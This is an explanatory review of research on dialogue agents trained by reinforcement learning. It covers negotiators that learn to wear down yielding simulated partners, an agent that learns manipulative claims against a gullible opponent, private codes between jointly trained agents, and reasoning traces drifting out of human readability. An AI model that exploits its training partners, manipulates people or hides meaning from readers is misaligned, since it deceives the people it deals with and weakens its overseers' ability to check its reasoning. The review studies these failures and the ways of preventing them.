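| Selfish | Selfish policy | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.71% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.15% |
| Fair | Fair policy | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.00% |
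| Fair | Selfish policy | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.15% |

Training a selfish policy with a selfish partner halved the share of failed negotiations. The reward was still the policy's own score, so the policy must have improved because insisting no longer worked reliably during training. Training with the fair partner had the opposite effect, presumably because that partner also yielded easily. This supports the view that the partner caused much of the stubbornness.

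The benefit went mainly to the people, whose average score rose from 4.70 to 6.18 points. The six policies' own scores did not differ significantly. In this sample, policies with the fair reward scored at least as well as the standard selfish one, although they weren't trained to maximise their own points. These results give a developer who wants a tougher negotiator little reason to use the usual training method.

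### Bargaining over Craigslist listings

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies bargaining over used goods instead of hats and balls. Workers played buyer and seller in 6,682 dialogues based on 1,402 listings from Craigslist, a classified advertising site. Both players see the asking price, and the buyer also has a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of that price. Either player can submit a formal offer, accept or reject one, or quit. The conversations are richer than in the item game, with buyers mentioning sick mothers and sellers offering free delivery.

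The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning does damage when it acts directly on words, and compared two designs. In the word-level design, a neural network receives the conversation and produces the reply word by word, as in the work of Lewis and colleagues. The other design has three parts:

- A parser uses simple rules to turn each incoming message into a dialogue act, such as propose(150) for "How about 150?"
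- A manager, which is a neural network, chooses the next act. It has fewer than ten types of act to choose from, including greeting, asking, countering and insisting, and it fills in a price where one is needed.
- A generator looks up a suitable sentence from the human dialogues and inserts the price.

Reinforcement learning changes only the manager. The wording always comes from something a person wrote.

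The researchers first trained both designs to imitate the human dialogues, then trained each one for 5,000 simulated conversations against a fixed imitation model, with three alternative rewards. The utility reward is 1 if the agreed price is the policy's own target (the asking price, for a seller), 0 if it is halfway between the two targets and −1 if it is the other side's target. The fairness reward is higher when the outcomes are more equal, and the length reward is the number of messages in the conversation. A failed negotiation scores −1 under all three.

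In one example, a television is listed at $275 and the buyer's private target is $192. A sale at $192 gives the buyer 1 point and the seller −1. Two human players settled on $225, worth about 0.2 to the buyer and −0.2 to the seller. If the buyer insists on $192, the seller scores −1 whether they accept or refuse, so a seller who cared only about points would have no reason to give in. The imitation model produces whatever usually comes next in human dialogues, regardless of the score, and most of those dialogues end in a sale.

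### What the word-level policies learned

Nine systems and a group of human players took part in the final test. After each chat, workers rated their partner from 1 to 5 on reasonable human behaviour. Human players averaged 4.3 on the Craigslist task, while the word-level policies trained by reinforcement learning scored between 1.7 and 1.9.

The policies had learned to repeat a few sentences. The three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of everything the utility-seeking policy wrote, and the figure was 100% for the fairness-seeking and length-seeking policies. The utility-seeking policy almost always opened by saying that it could pick the item up, then named its target price. The length-seeking policy produced stock phrases until the other side submitted an offer. In the item-division game, the policies usually chose a demand, such as "i need the ball", and repeated it word for word.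 The fairness-seeking policy was an exception, because most of its offers were reasonable and people accepted them straight away.

These figures come from word-level training with very little to keep the model's language human-like. Lewis and colleagues alternated reward-driven updates with supervised updates, which train the model to imitate human text. For the item-division game, He and colleagues state that they left out both the supervised updates and rollouts to make the comparison with their own design fair. Their account of the Craigslist training doesn't mention supervised updates either. The 100% figures therefore don't measure the full 2017 method, whose policies rephrased their demands and could still hold a conversation.

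### Acceptable language, same stubbornness

The policies trained on dialogue acts were easier to talk to. Their ratings on the Craigslist task ranged from 2.8 to 3.0, and each reward produced a recognisable style. The policy rewarded for length asked more questions when it was buying (42.4% of its messages, against 30.2% for other models) and waited for the other side to submit an offer. The policy rewarded for fairness aimed for the middle of the price range.

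The utility-seeking policy still did not compromise. It reached agreement with people in 22% of Craigslist chats, even fewer than its word-level counterpart, which did so in 31%. The table compares its results with those of other systems.

| System on the Craigslist task | Human-likeness | Deals | Utility per deal | Utility if a failure counts as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.15 |
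| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Utility-seeking, words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Utility-seeking, acts | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | −0.56 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The published utilities must leave out failed negotiations, since a policy that fails in 78% of its chats could hardly average 1.00 otherwise. When failures are counted as they were in training, the act-level policy scored much lower with people than the imitation model it started from, even though it had been trained to maximise this score. The word-level policy scored slightly higher than its own, weaker starting point.

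On the item-division game, the average score with people fell from 4.7 to 2.9 for the word-level model and from 5.2 to 3.3 for the act-level one. Lewis and colleagues recorded a fall of only 0.4 points. The missing supervised updates could be one reason for the difference, but the two studies tested different people and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The experiment thus separates repetitive wording from a strategy of insistence, two faults that occur together in the word-level policies. A generator that borrows human sentences prevents most of the repetitive wording, but good wording can hide the insistence. In one of the published chats, a length-seeking act-level policy acts as the buyer of a fitness tracker listed at $60. It asks whether the seller would consider $36, suggests $36, then apologises and asks whether the seller would accept $36. The seller says that $50 is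 the lowest possible price, and the policy submits a formal offer of $36. A human buyer might write any of these messages, but none of them takes account of the seller's answers.

This also limits what a fluency test can show. The utility-seeking act-level policy received a human-likeness rating of 2.8, close to the word-level imitation model's 3.0, but made less than a third as many deals.

### The explanation and the compromise rule

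He et al. attribute the repeated demands to the training partner. They write that their imitation model often agrees after a few turns of insistence, whereas people get annoyed with a partner who never compromises. They add that a model fitted to conversations between humans may misrepresent how humans behave towards a bot.

The paper does not report how often the imitation model gave in or how often the trained policies reached agreement in simulation, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the paired scores of Lewis and colleagues. But the two groups arrived at the same explanation using different tasks and models, and the later experiment with a selfish training partner supports it.

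The Stanford researchers also tried a remedy without reinforcement learning. A simple statistical model of human dialogues chose the type of the next act, and hand-written rules supplied the contents. On the Craigslist task, the system always split the difference in its counter-offers, rejected any offer below a minimum and accepted the rest. On the item-division game, it estimated what the partner wanted. When the two disagreed, it gave up the item it valued least relative to the partner's estimated value, and asked for one that the partner didn't seem to need.

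On the Craigslist task, this system reached a deal in 75% of chats, with a utility of 0.23 per deal and a human-likeness rating of 3.6, the highest of any system tested. Plain imitation of dialogue acts produced more deals (84%) but a lower utility per deal (0.06). If a failure counts as −1, their average scores are close, at −0.08 for this system and −0.11 for imitation. The rules helped more clearly on the item-division game, where agreement rose from 67% to 72% and human-likeness from 3.2 to 4.2, while the average score stayed at 5.2.

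The comparison shows that being willing to compromise gets better results with people. But the researchers added the rules to an imitation model, so it doesn't show that they would fix a policy already trained to insist. The researchers also had to know in advance that stubbornness was the problem. A rule about splitting the difference doesn't prevent other problems, such as the false "I agree".

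Selfish negotiating agents sometimes beat people. In *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), 38 players each played three rounds of contract negotiation against each of five agents, and the selfish agents usually outscored them. The players were the researchers' colleagues, who received a reward for every game they outscored the agent in. But outscoring an opponent is a weak test. The combined policy of Lewis and colleagues also outscored its human partners, yet its average score was no higher than the imitation model's.

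### Opponents that believe everything

Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning would find a weakness that researchers had deliberately built into an opponent. In *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours*, Efstathiou and Lemon (2014) designed a trading game called Taikun with three resources. The learning agent needs four wheat and five rocks, and its opponent needs four wheat and five sheep. In each round, a hidden event changes both players' holdings, and each player may then propose to swap one resource for another. The first player to collect what it needs wins.

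The opponent followed fixed rules and, in the first version, could not be manipulated. After 1.5 million training games, the agent won 49.5% of 20,000 test games against it and lost 45.6%. The researchers then gave the agent three extra messages, of the form "I really need rock", and made the opponent gullible. After such a message, the opponent became less likely to hand over the resource named and more likely to hand over the other two. The agent was rewarded only for winning, not for sending these messages. Its share of wins rose to 59.2%, and its losses fell to 39.8%. The paper's abstract puts the improvement at 15.47% of games, but that is how much the margin between wins and losses grew, while the share of wins rose by 9.67 percentage points.

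The paper presents this as learning to bluff and lie, but nearly all the agent's statements in this experiment were true. It claimed to need rock 87,123 times, wheat 68,974 times and sheep, which it didn't need, only 18 times. The opponent withheld whatever the agent named, so these claims brought the agent sheep. That deprived the opponent of a resource it required, and the agent could later trade the sheep back for rocks. If the counts cover the 20,000 test games, the agent made almost eight such claims per game, and the opponent kept acting on them. *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents*, a shorter paper by the same team, describes a version with different training settings, in which wins rose from 49.2% to 55.6%. There, the agent often claimed to need wheat, which was true, and sheep, which was false. The opponent reacts the same way whether a claim is true or false.

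Efstathiou and Lemon also tested opponents that could detect manipulation. The chance of detection began at one in ten and grew with every manipulative message. When the penalty for detection was losing the right to trade for the rest of the game, the agent continued to manipulate and won 53.2% of games. When the penalty was immediate defeat, it won only 36.1%, fewer than a baseline agent that had no manipulative messages. Efstathiou and Lemon attribute this to insufficient training, with 350,000 practice games instead of 1.5 million, since the agent could have matched the baseline by never using those messages.

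The experiments show that a policy can learn from wins and losses alone how a credulous partner reacts. No humans played against these agents, so it's unclear how many of the extra wins depended on unrealistic responses.

### Language models as bargaining partners

Modern language models may yield to repeated demands as the imitation models of 2017 and 2018 did, but for a different reason. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models routinely abandon a contested position after limited resistance, and attributes this to training that makes assistants agreeable and eager for consensus. A policy that practises against such a model could learn that resistance works, just as earlier policies did with partners fitted to dialogues that mostly ended in deals.

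A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measured a trained agent wearing down a language-model partner and then failing to do the same with people. Several recent projects train agents in settings where this could happen. Hua and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six bargaining and scheduling tasks, including the item-division game and the Craigslist task. As a buyer, the trained model opened below its target price in 78% of negotiations, compared with 3% before training. Humans often open with low bids too, so this figure alone doesn't indicate exploitation. It would if the model then refused to raise its offer and succeeded only with other models.

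*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter agent passed through four stages in training, from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. It earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, and it kept its advantage against hostile personas and against stronger counterparties that it had not met in training. This makes it less likely that the agent succeeded by exploiting a quirk of one particular partner, though it may still have exploited one that many language models share, such as the readiness to concede that Hua and colleagues describe.

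Persuasion raises a similar problem because a fundraiser can keep asking. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained an agent to ask for donations to Save the Children. The agent chooses among 27 persuasive strategies, and a language model from Mistral plays the potential donor. When generating training conversations, the researchers allowed at most three donation requests and stopped after ten turns, which leaves less room for a strategy of asking until the donor gives in.

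In Zeng and colleagues' published example, the simulated donor volunteers to contribute after two short appeals, before the agent has asked for an amount, so the agent has no need to press it. When the agent does ask, the donor takes the fundraiser's role and asks whether $2 would feel comfortable. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may respond unrealistically. They also evaluated the agent with predicted rewards instead of human donors, and the model that predicts agreement explained only about 1.5% of the variation in real agreement scores. An agent that had learned to pester people could therefore do well on this evaluation.

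## How agents that learn together drift from human language

Lewis and colleagues kept their negotiator's training partner fixed because the agents' messages diverged from human language when both agents learned. They report this in one sentence, with no figures or examples, but later experiments have measured the effect. Researchers call it language drift, meaning that a trained agent's messages move away from human language in form, in literal meaning or in how people understand them.

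Training with a fixed partner does not entirely prevent drift. After reinforcement learning, the negotiator predicted human messages slightly worse, with perplexity on test dialogues rising from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that the increase may reflect different bargaining decisions as well as less human-like wording.

### How two learners arrive at a private code

Take a game in which a speaker sends a message m about a situation x, and a listener responds with an action a. The speaker's policy is π_θ(m | x) and the listener's is L_φ(a | m). Training adjusts both θ and φ to increase the average reward:

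J(θ, φ) = E[ R(x, a) ]

The message affects the reward R only through the listener's response, and no person takes part. Suppose the speaker swaps the words "book" and "hat" in everything it writes, and the listener swaps them back in everything it reads. Every game ends as it did before, so J stays the same, although a human listener would hand over the wrong item. There are about 3.6 million ways to match ten words one-to-one with ten meanings, and a pair of agents that shares any one of them can earn the same reward.

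A fixed listener rules out most of these codes. If it still reads "hat" as hat, a speaker that swaps the words immediately loses reward. A listener that learns can adapt to the speaker, which then no longer loses reward for the swap.

This explains why a pair can drift from English without penalty, but not why it would start to. An invented example shows one way the drift could begin. The speaker must indicate either the brighter or the darker of two pictures, and it can say only "the boy is smiling" or "the sun is out". Both sentences are true of both pictures, so a listener that relies on their English meaning is right half the time. By chance, the speaker says "the boy is smiling" in 55% of games about the brighter picture and 45% of games about the darker one, and "the sun is out" in the rest.

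1. The listener earns slightly more by choosing the brighter picture after "the boy is smiling" and the darker one after "the sun is out". If it always does so, the pair succeeds in 55% of games.
2. The speaker now earns more when it follows the same pattern, so its updates strengthen the habit.
3. A stronger habit makes the listener's rule more reliable, and the two can continue adapting until they succeed every time.

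A person would still be right only half the time. If the listener had stayed fixed and guessed at random, the speaker would have earned the same reward with either sentence, so the reward would not have strengthened its habit.

Even negotiators, who compete for items, must understand each other to reach a deal, but nothing requires that people understand them.

### The Facebook bots in the press

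In the summer of 2017, news outlets turned the negotiation research into a story about machines with a secret language. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected some of the headlines. One claimed that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug, and another that Facebook had killed an AI that invented a language "because English was slow".

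The evidence was a short exchange between two agents, Bob and Alice, which the Poetry Foundation reprinted. Bob's first message begins "i can i i everything else". Alice answers that balls "have zero" and then repeats "to me" eight times. The words are English and the agents are evidently dividing items, but the sentences are ungrammatical.

Fortune (2026) translates a similar message, interpreting the repeated "i" to mean that the speaker wants three items and the other side can have everything else. Repetition could well have stood for a number, but confirming this would require comparing the repetitions with the items the agents received over many games, which the 2017 paper does not do. Some of the repetition may have meant nothing, since the reward did not penalise it.

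Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave essentially this explanation at the time. According to WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017), he told a reporter that the agents had received no reward for speaking as a person would. In a post on 31 July 2017, quoted by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, he called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and objected that the reports equated changing an experiment's parameters with shutting down an AI.

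The researchers did stop training the agents this way, but they did so because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and a private code was useless for that. Fortune reports that they adjusted the parameters and continued the research. The transcript doesn't support the claim about slow English either. One message repeats "to me" eight times, which hardly makes bargaining faster. BOOM adds that the agents were part of a research project that Facebook had not released to users, and that researchers were already familiar with such private codes.

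### Codes built from meaningless symbols

Bob and Alice started from a model of English. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) instead gave two agents symbols with no prior meaning, to see what kind of language the reward alone would produce.

The answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The questioner doesn't see the object but has a task, such as finding out its colour and shape. They exchange two questions and two answers, each a single symbol, and the questioner then guesses. Both agents receive 1 point if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong. They train on 80% of the objects, and the researchers test them on the rest.

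| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers earlier turns | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for the whole object. Several codes could stand for the same object. These codes worked perfectly in training but usually failed on new objects, because the two agents had no agreed codes for them.

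Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already found this shortcut in a similar game. When their answerer had at least as many symbols as there were objects, it used a single symbol to identify the whole object, whatever the question was.

The second setting provides three question symbols, one for each attribute, and twelve answer symbols, one for each possible value. A person would probably use them that way. The agents instead conveyed the whole task in the first question, and the answerer then used two symbols together to identify the pair of values. A symbol's meaning depended on the task and on whether it came first or second. This was possible because two answers from a set of twelve allow 144 combinations, while each task has only 16 possible outcomes.

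The agents developed a more regular language when Kottur and colleagues allowed only four answer symbols and erased the answerer's memory between turns. Each question symbol then stood for one attribute, and each answer symbol had a consistent meaning for that attribute. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either. The language was still not English, and a person would have needed a dictionary to use it.

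The first two codes earned as much training reward as the last. Intelligible structure helped the agents with unfamiliar objects, but they developed it only when the restrictions removed the easier alternatives. Because these agents didn't start with a human language, the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model of English would drift.

### Three kinds of drift and their measures

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained speakers with and without knowledge of English and tested them with people. Their game uses cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. The speaker and listener see the same two pictures, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker describes the target, and the listener chooses a picture. The speaker's reward is 1 if the choice is right and −1 if it is wrong. The listener learns at the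 same time from the correct answers.

English is good enough for this game. In a test, one person chose the most helpful of the existing human captions and another guessed the picture. The guesses were correct in 97% of 50 rounds on the harder set, where the two pictures are similar, compared with 81% when the caption was chosen at random.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a message m about a picture i can depart from human language:

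- **Structural drift** affects fluency and grammar. Its measure is log p(m), the log probability of the message under a language model trained on human text. One of their speakers produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word.
- **Semantic drift** affects literal meaning. Its measure is log p(m | i), the log probability of the message under a model that also sees the target picture. The researchers also count how many words and three-word sequences the message shares with human captions. One speaker wrote that a tent was "in the tree" when it stood on the ground.
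- **Pragmatic drift** is a difference between how people interpret a message and how the speaker's trained partner does. Its measure is the partner's success rate minus the success rate of human listeners.

The table shows four speakers' results on the harder set. The first learned only from human captions, the second only from the reward, and the other two from both, with little or no protection against drift. Each speaker trained alongside a listener, and the researchers collected 400 human judgements per speaker.

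| Speaker's training | log p(m) | log p(m given i) | Success with co-trained listener | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| Reward only | n/a | n/a | 0.98 | 0.50 | +0.48 |
| Captions, then reward | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.82 | 0.62 | +0.20 |
| Captions and reward together | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.94 | 0.71 | +0.23 |

The reward-only speaker was the best of the four with its partner and the worst with people, who did no better than a coin toss. But it had only 100 meaningless symbols and never learned English, so people had no way to understand it. Its score shows that success with a trained partner can reveal little about how useful a speaker is to people, but it doesn't measure how far a speaker that knows English drifts from the language.

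The third speaker is better evidence because it first learned to write captions and then trained for reward. Its success rate was 5 percentage points higher than the captions-only speaker's with the trained listener, but 16 points lower with people. With 400 judgements per speaker, a 16-point drop would rarely happen by chance.

A log probability of −8.63 corresponds to a message the language model would produce about once in 5,600 attempts, and −18.08 to about once in 71 million. But each extra word lowers the total, so the score of −442 may partly reflect long strings of repeated words. A garbled message also has a low probability under the model that is given the picture, even if its words suit the scene, so the second measure doesn't separate wrong meaning from bad grammar. Word overlap, by contrast, can give credit to the right words in a senseless order.

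The pragmatic gap depends on both private meanings and how well each listener plays. People may be better than a small neural network at interpreting a good caption, which would make the gap negative. The change in the gap during training is more informative than its absolute size.

### True captions with a private meaning

A speaker might avoid pragmatic drift if everything it wrote were fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target picture. Reinforcement learning changed which caption it chose, but never the wording. The researchers then let the reward change more parts of the two agents.

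| Parts that joint training could change | Success with co-trained listener | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Also the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Also the listener's image network | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The trained pair improved by 8 percentage points, but people's success fell by 4 points. If the researchers again collected 400 judgements per speaker, chance could produce a drop close to that size. The evidence that the pair developed a private understanding is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the captions worse for people.

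In one game, the speaker chose the caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A human listener could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had attached an extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target picture had darker pixels, but they did not identify the signal.

The choice of caption can easily carry such a signal. The listener needs only one bit to choose between two pictures, and a choice among five true captions can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, apart from anything the words mean. For example, a pair of agents could use captions with an even number of words for the brighter picture and an odd number for the darker one. Every caption would pass a test of grammar and accuracy, and the problem would show up only in a test with another listener.

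People also form private conventions, such as a nickname two colleagues give a machine, but they can usually explain the name to a newcomer. The trained speaker had trained only with listeners that knew its convention, and would have used the same caption with a stranger.

### Visual dialogue and the test with people

Joint training doesn't always ruin an agent's English. Das and colleagues also trained a questioner and an answerer to talk about photographs. The questioner reads a one-sentence description of a hidden photograph, asks ten questions and predicts a list of numbers that represents the image. Both agents receive a reward in each round t:

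rₜ = ‖y − ŷₜ₋₁‖² − ‖y − ŷₜ‖²

Here y is the true list and ŷₜ is the questioner's prediction after round t. The reward is positive when a round brings the prediction closer to y. The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are summed, leaving the total improvement over the conversation. This formula has no term for human understanding either. The researchers made the agents communicate in words partly because an answerer that could send numbers would ignore the questions and transmit the image's list.

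Both agents first learned to imitate human dialogues, and the researchers then replaced imitation with reward one round of the conversation at a time. After ten rounds, the jointly trained pair ranked the correct photograph more than 3 percentile points higher than a pair that had only learned by imitation. The answerer also gave fewer evasive, unhelpful replies such as "I can't see".

People could follow the trained agents' conversations too. Das and colleagues showed people a finished dialogue and 16 pictures, and asked them to guess which picture it was about. The right picture's average rank in people's guesses was 3.70 after dialogues between imitation-only agents and 2.73 after dialogues between jointly trained ones. In this case, joint training made the messages more useful to readers.

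However, the questioner also learned to ask the kinds of questions that its partner answered well. This helped the two agents work together, but people and neural networks have different strengths, so some of the benefit may disappear when a person answers. People who only read the finished dialogues cannot detect this loss.

*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) put people in the questioner's role. Workers on Mechanical Turk asked either the imitation-only answerer or the jointly trained one nine questions, then clicked on pictures until they found the right one. They earned a bonus for good guesses. Over 560 games, they needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the imitation-only answerer and 7.19 with the jointly trained one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Workers' ratings of the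 two for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities did not differ significantly either.

The researchers conclude that the progress AI agents made with each other did not carry over to people. Their comparison of all six possible teams supports a narrower conclusion. The scores are average numbers of guesses, so lower is better.

| Questioner | With imitation-only answerer | With jointly trained answerer |
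|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitation-only agent | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Jointly trained agent | 4.7 | 4.7 |

When agents played with each other, almost all the improvement came from the questioner. Replacing the answerer reduced the number of guesses by at most 0.3, even when an agent asked the questions. The human test removed the trained questioner and kept the answerer, whose training had made little difference. A null result was therefore likely, whether or not the agents had adapted to each other.

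The bottom row is also evidence against a private code. The jointly trained questioner did just as well with an answerer that had not been jointly trained, so its improvement did not depend on signals that only its training partner could read. But both answerers started from the same imitation model, so they could share weaknesses that people lack. Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose the missing experiment, in which people would answer the trained questioner's questions.

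### Reasoning traces and drift without a partner

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the problems have checkable answers and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a preprint by Sullivan and Koller dated 2 October 2026, studies how this training affects the language of the reasoning.

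No second agent takes part. The model writes a trace z in response to a problem x and then uses the trace to produce an answer y. Its probability of giving a particular answer is

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The same parameters determine both factors, so one model both writes and reads the trace. If it starts using a word in a new sense, it can also learn to read the word in that sense. This resembles the private code that two agents can develop when trained together, but here the reward doesn't depend on another agent's response. A wrong answer gets no reward however the model words its reasoning, so this kind of drift is not simulator exploitation.

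Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average KL divergence between human text and the model's text, over the trace and answer together. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and grows as the model gives human-written text less probability. They prove that drift can increase without limit while the expected reward never falls. To do so, they mix the original model with one that always writes the trace a person would be least likely to write, followed by the most probable answer. As the second model's share grows, every other trace becomes vanishingly rare, but the answers get no worse. Under supervised training on written solutions, drift has a finite limit, because the training data include the traces and the model must keep giving them reasonable probability.

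Another theorem holds that any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning for better performance. But their definition counts confidence in the answer as drift. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning but makes a mistake only once in a million attempts. Its drift is about 1.06 and would rise towards infinity as mistakes became rarer.

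They acknowledge that the answers alone can produce this drift, but reply that, on a problem people usually get wrong, a correct answer after a typical human trace would mean the trace had acquired a new interpretation. However, a model could also write, in plain English, a correct argument that people had not thought of. The theorem doesn't show that this would lower its reward.

The experiments compare the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. To measure readability, Sullivan and Koller cut each trace short at ten points and had three other small models guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reward training were harder to follow than those from supervised training, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen,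 there was almost no difference.

Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour. Their conclusion fits the results, but it rests on one exception among three models and a single set of problems. The readers were language models, so the test doesn't directly measure how well people could follow the traces.

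The published examples are mostly readable, with small shifts in meaning. In a problem about the cost of grooming a dog after a discount, the original price appears in the trace as "the total cost of the dog", but the $70 given for the grooming is correct. In another, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. This appears as "2 - 25 = 23", which is false but leads to the right answer. Larger models have produced stranger text. Sullivan and Koller quote a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, from an evaluation by the research organisation METR, that includes the phrase "Ear illusions".

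A negotiator whose language has drifted fails when it has to deal with a person, but a reasoning model whose traces have drifted can still give its user the right answer. The traces are harder to follow for anyone checking how the model reached that answer. Another model may not be a reliable substitute for a human reader. In a further test, Llama models trained for reward on the same problems, from the same starting point but with different random seeds, were worse at following one another's traces than their supervised counterparts were. The same was true of Gemma models.

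## Methods that keep trained agents close to human language

Two agents can earn as much task reward with a private code as with English, so the reward alone is not enough to keep them close to English. Researchers have added human text, penalties and fixed partners to training, or limited which parts of the model the reward can change.

### A frozen partner and interleaved human text

Besides keeping the training partner fixed, Lewis and colleagues mixed human text into their negotiator's training. After every four updates that raised the reward, the training program made one supervised update on 16 examples from the human dialogues. These updates lower

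L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(m | h) ]

where m is a message that a person wrote after the history h. Test perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

The researchers also had each model rank 2,083 human messages by how probable they were at a given point in a dialogue. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the average rank of the message that the person had actually sent, which was 522nd for the imitation model and 518th after training. The average fell to 844th when the imitation model planned with rollouts. Rollouts only choose among messages that the model itself has drafted, so a policy can make very different choices from people while its English stays the same.

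Supervised updates preserve a policy's ability to predict human messages, but a policy can keep most of that ability and still often write gibberish. Suppose a policy behaves like the imitation model in 59% of its messages and writes gibberish in the rest. Every human message is then 0.59 times as probable as under the imitation model. For an average message of 7.6 words, this raises per-word perplexity by about 7%, which matches the measured increase. Lewis and colleagues' negotiators could converse with people, so they did not behave this way, but the perplexity figure alone would not rule it out.

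*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) reported worse results from the same recipe, using a different network but the same four-to-one ratio. Perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, and the number of different replies the policy used across the test negotiations fell from 109 to 5. The policy had learned to insist on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in. Freezing a partner stops it from adopting a private code but does not fix the weaknesses it already has.

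### KL penalties and multi-task training

A KL penalty acts on what the policy writes. Training maximises

J(θ) − β · E[ Σ_m π_θ(m | x) · log( π_θ(m | x) / π_ref(m | x) ) ]

Here x is the situation, π_ref is the reference model (a copy of the model frozen before reinforcement learning), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if the policy often writes messages that the reference model would almost never write.

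Lazaridou and colleagues tested this penalty in their picture-guessing game. They also tried multi-task training, which minimises the reward loss plus λ times the loss on human captions at every step. Two speakers in the table choose among a frozen model's sentences, a method explained below. The last column shows success with people after the researchers retrained four of the speakers with a fixed listener.

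| Speaker | log p(m) | Success with co-trained listener | Success with people | With people, after training with fixed listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | −8.63 | 0.77 | 0.78 | – |
| Reward, no KL penalty | −442.00 | 0.82 | 0.62 | – |
| Reward, KL penalty | −11.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | −18.08 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Multi-task, λ = 1 | −10.68 | 0.90 | 0.69 | – |
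| Reranker, product of experts | −10.18 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Reranker, noisy channel | −10.02 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The KL penalty made the speaker far more fluent and raised its success with people from 0.62 to 0.69. But the speaker trained only on captions scored 0.78, so reward training still lowered success even with the penalty. In one example, the penalised speaker wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but false. Giving human captions ten times as much weight in multi-task training also improved fluency but didn't help people choose the right picture.

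A KL penalty can fail to remove private meanings. In the earlier invented example, two captions are both true of both pictures, but the speaker and listener use one to mean the brighter picture and the other to mean the darker one. Suppose the reference model writes each caption half the time, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The best speaker then follows the code in 98% of games when the penalty weight β is 0.5, and in 73% when β is 2. The penalty makes the code less reliable, but the code is still worth using because both captions are ordinary English.

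### Reranking sentences from a frozen model

Lazaridou and colleagues got their best results with people by preventing the reward from changing the language model. They first trained a captioning model on human captions, then froze it. For each target picture, the frozen model drafted 20 captions, and a separate reranker learned through reinforcement learning which one to send.

They tried two formulas for the probability of choosing a caption s. In the product of experts, it is proportional to

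f(s, both pictures) · p(s | target)^λ

where f is a learned score and p is the caption's probability under the frozen model. The version in the table sets λ to 0, so the choice among the drafts depends only on f. The noisy-channel reranker uses

q(target | s, both pictures) · p(s | target)

where q is the speaker's own estimate of how likely the listener is to pick the target after reading s.

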